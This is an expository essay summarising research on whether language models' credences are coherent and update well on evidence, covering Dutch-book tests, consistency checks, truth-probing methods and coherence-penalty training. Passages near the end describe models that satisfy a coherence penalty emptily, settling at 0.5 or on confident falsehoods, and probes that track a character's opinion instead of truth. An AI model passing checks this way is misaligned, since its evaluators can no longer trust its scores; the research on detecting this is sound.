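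When someone has wrong expectations about the evidence, their later credence can be less calibrated than their earlier one but more accurate. For example, the doctor who underestimated her test's rate of false alarms has a credence of 0.75 after a positive result, but only 60% of such patients are ill. Her starting credence of 0.30 was perfectly calibrated, yet her Brier score improves from 0.21 before the test to about 0.17 after it because the result is so informative about each patient.

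A failed check does not necessarily indicate a fault. The woman looking at the faint dial updates correctly on true evidence, yet her average credence rises.

### Testing the response to evidence

A model may also expect the right evidence and then respond to it badly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this by comparing each update with the one that the model's own probabilities require. If c₁ and c₂ are two hypotheses and x is the evidence, Bayes' theorem implies

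log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the speaker's stated preference for "social observers". If the model assigns this statement twice the probability under Austen as under Shakespeare, it should double the odds of Austen. The model could be wrong about what Austen's admirers say and still pass, so the test separates bad updating from wrong expectations.

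Imran and colleagues measured the correlation between expected and observed updates on 6,460 cases for each model. The correlation was positive for every model and rose with model size, reaching about 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen models they tested. Across models, this coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

A correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also fitted a line to the observed updates against the expected ones, and its gradient was below 1 for every model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.457. Random errors in the expected updates would also flatten the line, but they can't explain the whole shortfall. Even if they caused all the scatter, Llama's true gradient would be at most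 0.457 / 0.739² ≈ 0.84, where 0.739 is its correlation.

Underweighting evidence is one of the errors that produce a positive slope in the regression of updates on priors, so this result could help explain such slopes. But Imran and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and they used the probability of particular sentences as a stand-in for credence.

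### Three ways to pass

If a model gives every claim a credence of 0.5, its credences never drift. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that it also passes three of their ten checks on credences held at one time. Its credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, it gives paraphrases the same credence, and its credence in a claim equals the weighted average of its credences in that claim supposing that another is true and supposing that it is false. But its credences in four mutually exclusive answers to a question sum to 2, when they should sum to at most 1.

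A dogmatist who gives A a credence of 0.8 and never changes it also satisfies the martingale condition. He can fail the test that Imran and colleagues used if he admits that some report is twice as likely when A is true as when it is false, because he should then raise his credence when the report arrives. If he denies that any evidence bears on A, he passes that test too.

The hardest case for these checks is a model that reports a character's beliefs. As Dragonevskiy notes, nobody can guarantee a profit against a consistent flat-earther with bets that exploit the logical relations between claims. If the character also reasons well from its false starting point, its credences won't drift. A researcher can name different characters in the prompt and see whether the credences change to match, but this won't reveal a character that the model adopts in every conversation.

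A model's internal state may also change without affecting its answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose it chooses a cat, answers that the animal can't fly, and then switches to a dog. Both animals fit that answer, so only reading the model's activations could detect the change.

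### Checks at one time and across time

Two simple models show why a researcher needs both kinds of check. The later credences in the table are averages over many runs.

| | A, before | Not-A, before | A, after | Not-A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first model's credences drift, even though they can be coherent before and after in every run. The second model's credences never drift, but its credences in A and not-A sum to 1.20, so it is open to a Dutch book.

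The checks also constrain each other. If a model's later credences are always coherent, those in A and not-A sum to 1 in every run, and so do their averages. If neither credence drifts, the present ones must also sum to 1. So if a model starts with 0.60 in each and always ends up coherent, the two credences must fall by a total of 0.20 on average. When reasoning repairs incoherent quick answers, a researcher can therefore predict some drift from the quick answers alone.

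*From Prompts to Posteriors* shows that real models can pass one kind of check and fail the other. The stronger models were mostly coherent within a dialogue, but without reasoning, models of every family and release year failed to update accurately on evidence. Yamin and colleagues compare a test of whether a model's beliefs average correctly over possible evidence with their test of whether its stated beliefs account for its decisions. They point out that someone can act on the beliefs she states even if those beliefs don't form a valid probability distribution.

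### Searching for every Dutch book

Paleka and colleagues check one logical relation at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search for the best Dutch book against a whole set of credences. Let pᵢ be the model's credence in event i and bᵢ the number of $1 tickets a bettor buys on it, which is negative if he sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. His profit in outcome j is

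Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, chooses the tickets that give a trader the highest possible minimum profit across all outcomes. The program caps the total number of tickets bought and sold at one, because otherwise he could increase any profit without limit. By a theorem of de Finetti's, this minimum profit is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

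In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel, and he keeps (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ $0.011. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third, each by about 0.011, is also the smallest change that would make the credences consistent.

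Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date. Each model received the previous 60 daily returns and, in separate conversations, gave probabilities for 14 events built from four ranges for the next day's return. The average guaranteed profit against a model ran from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that assigned 0.5 to every event would lose $0.25.

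Coherence depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, but it may simply have made the numbers add up because it could see them together. Adding either a relevant news headline or the user remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made it less coherent. Averaging five replies helped little, because 95% of its answers were the same all five times.

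### What a correlation across models supports

The more coherent models were also more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence.

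Testing the models on daily stock returns may have strengthened the correlation. These returns are so hard to predict that a forecaster can do little better than give each event its usual frequency. If returns followed a bell curve, this would give a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Much of the difference in accuracy between models may therefore come from stray departures from those frequencies, which also create Dutch books. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy.

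Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores depends on the check. They tested forecasters built from eight models on questions from prediction websites and questions written from news articles. A positive number in the table means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
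|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Average over possible evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on averages over possible evidence is the closest to the martingale condition, but it was one of the weakest guides to accuracy. Its correlations were 0.77 and 0.06 under a second measure of inconsistency. The ten checks together did somewhat better than the knowledge test, so they probably measured more than general ability.

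Such correlations can help someone choose between similar models before the outcomes are known. They don't show that a particular model's credence of 0.7 is reliable, or that the model would forecast better if someone made it more coherent. Some models may be both less coherent and less accurate overall, which would produce the correlation even if each model were equally accurate on its coherent and incoherent answers. For a single model, a researcher should test whether it is also least accurate on the groups of questions where it is least coherent.

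### Consistent features that aren't truth

An earlier method relied on consistency to find out what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and trains a probe on the model's activations for both. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

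(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of setting both to 0.5. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 if the text contains the word "Banana" and 0 if it doesn't, and do the reverse for "No". Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

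Probes have learned such features in practice. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and trained probes without labels to detect whether each review was positive. Two of the training methods detected the added word instead and did no better than chance on the reviews. A third, contrast-consistent search, did the same in many runs, depending only on the probe's random starting values. When the text said what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted her opinion. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion would also pass a drift test as long as her opinion stayed the same.

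More recent methods have similar limits. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the task indicated that preference. On another task, human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

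*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on political statements that were true or false and leaned left or right. Most methods picked up the political leaning even with a prompt about truth. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Using more checks therefore helps only if they miss different errors, and the credences of a coherent character can pass many checks at once.

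### Training on a check

Finding a Dutch book requires no answer key, so developers could use Dutch books in training. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes generating sets of related events, asking the model for their probabilities, and penalising the profit a bettor could guarantee. The model should keep one role throughout each set, because two characters needn't assign the same probabilities, and each set should include several wordings of the same question. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can find them incoherent. But Andrews stresses that coherent credences can still be terrible, and proposes the penalty only as a supplement to other training.

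Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Moving both credences to 0.5 reduces it to 0.50. Training a model with a penalty for incoherence doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the model can avoid the penalty with any coherent credences, including 0.5 for everything or certainty in a falsehood.

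Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions correctly while penalising Dutch books. The median guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Some credences had settled at 0.5, and others had become extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth.

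Adding a penalty for squared error on claims with known answers made training more stable. Eight of ten runs then met the stability criterion, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without either penalty. So the method worked well only when training also used known answers. These results come from one researcher's experiments on small models and have not been peer reviewed.

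Training a model not to drift carries a similar risk. The model can stop drifting by using its knowledge earlier, which is the aim, or by ignoring later evidence. The self-consistency loss of Kim and colleagues discourages ignoring evidence by holding the later probabilities fixed, but the model then learns any errors in those probabilities.

### Tests that training hasn't touched

A researcher can look for empty compliance by testing the model on relations it wasn't trained on. Paleka and colleagues ran this kind of test on a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the profit from bets that exploit violations of a chosen relation. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on that relation, but not reliably on others, and they weren't reliably more accurate. The guarantee about squared error didn't apply, because it covers the total over a set of related questions and the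 program kept only one adjusted answer from each set.

Testing a model on new wording is a weaker check, but it is easy to run. Dragonevskiy trained a Phi-3.5 model with the penalty, using one Russian phrase for negation, and tested it with another. The median profit was 0.0052 with the new phrase, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. It was almost exactly zero with the phrase used in training. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new phrase, but some of it was specific to the original wording.

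Questions about related facts can also show whether the model has merely memorised matching numbers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) judges a model's belief in a fact partly by its answers about related facts. A model that is confident that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw should also be confident that she was born in Poland.

Looking inside the model can help distinguish a new belief from a new habit. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights and learn a user's preferences over five rounds. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, and another on the user's actual choices. On new cases, the first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference.

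Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to find beliefs about the user's preferences in both models, and the first model's beliefs were closer to the ideal. When they copied these beliefs into the second model, its recommendations improved, though not to the level of the first model's. This suggests that the beliefs partly cause the recommendations. But the models' recommendations were no closer to the ideal in cases where the probed beliefs were closer. A researcher could use the same methods on a model trained with a coherence penalty.

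Some questions with known answers are still necessary. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.22 before it reads the evidence and 0.16 afterwards. If training against drift changes these scores to 0.20 and 0.16, the model's early credences have improved and it still learns from the evidence. If both scores become 0.22, training has removed the drift by stopping the model from learning from the evidence.
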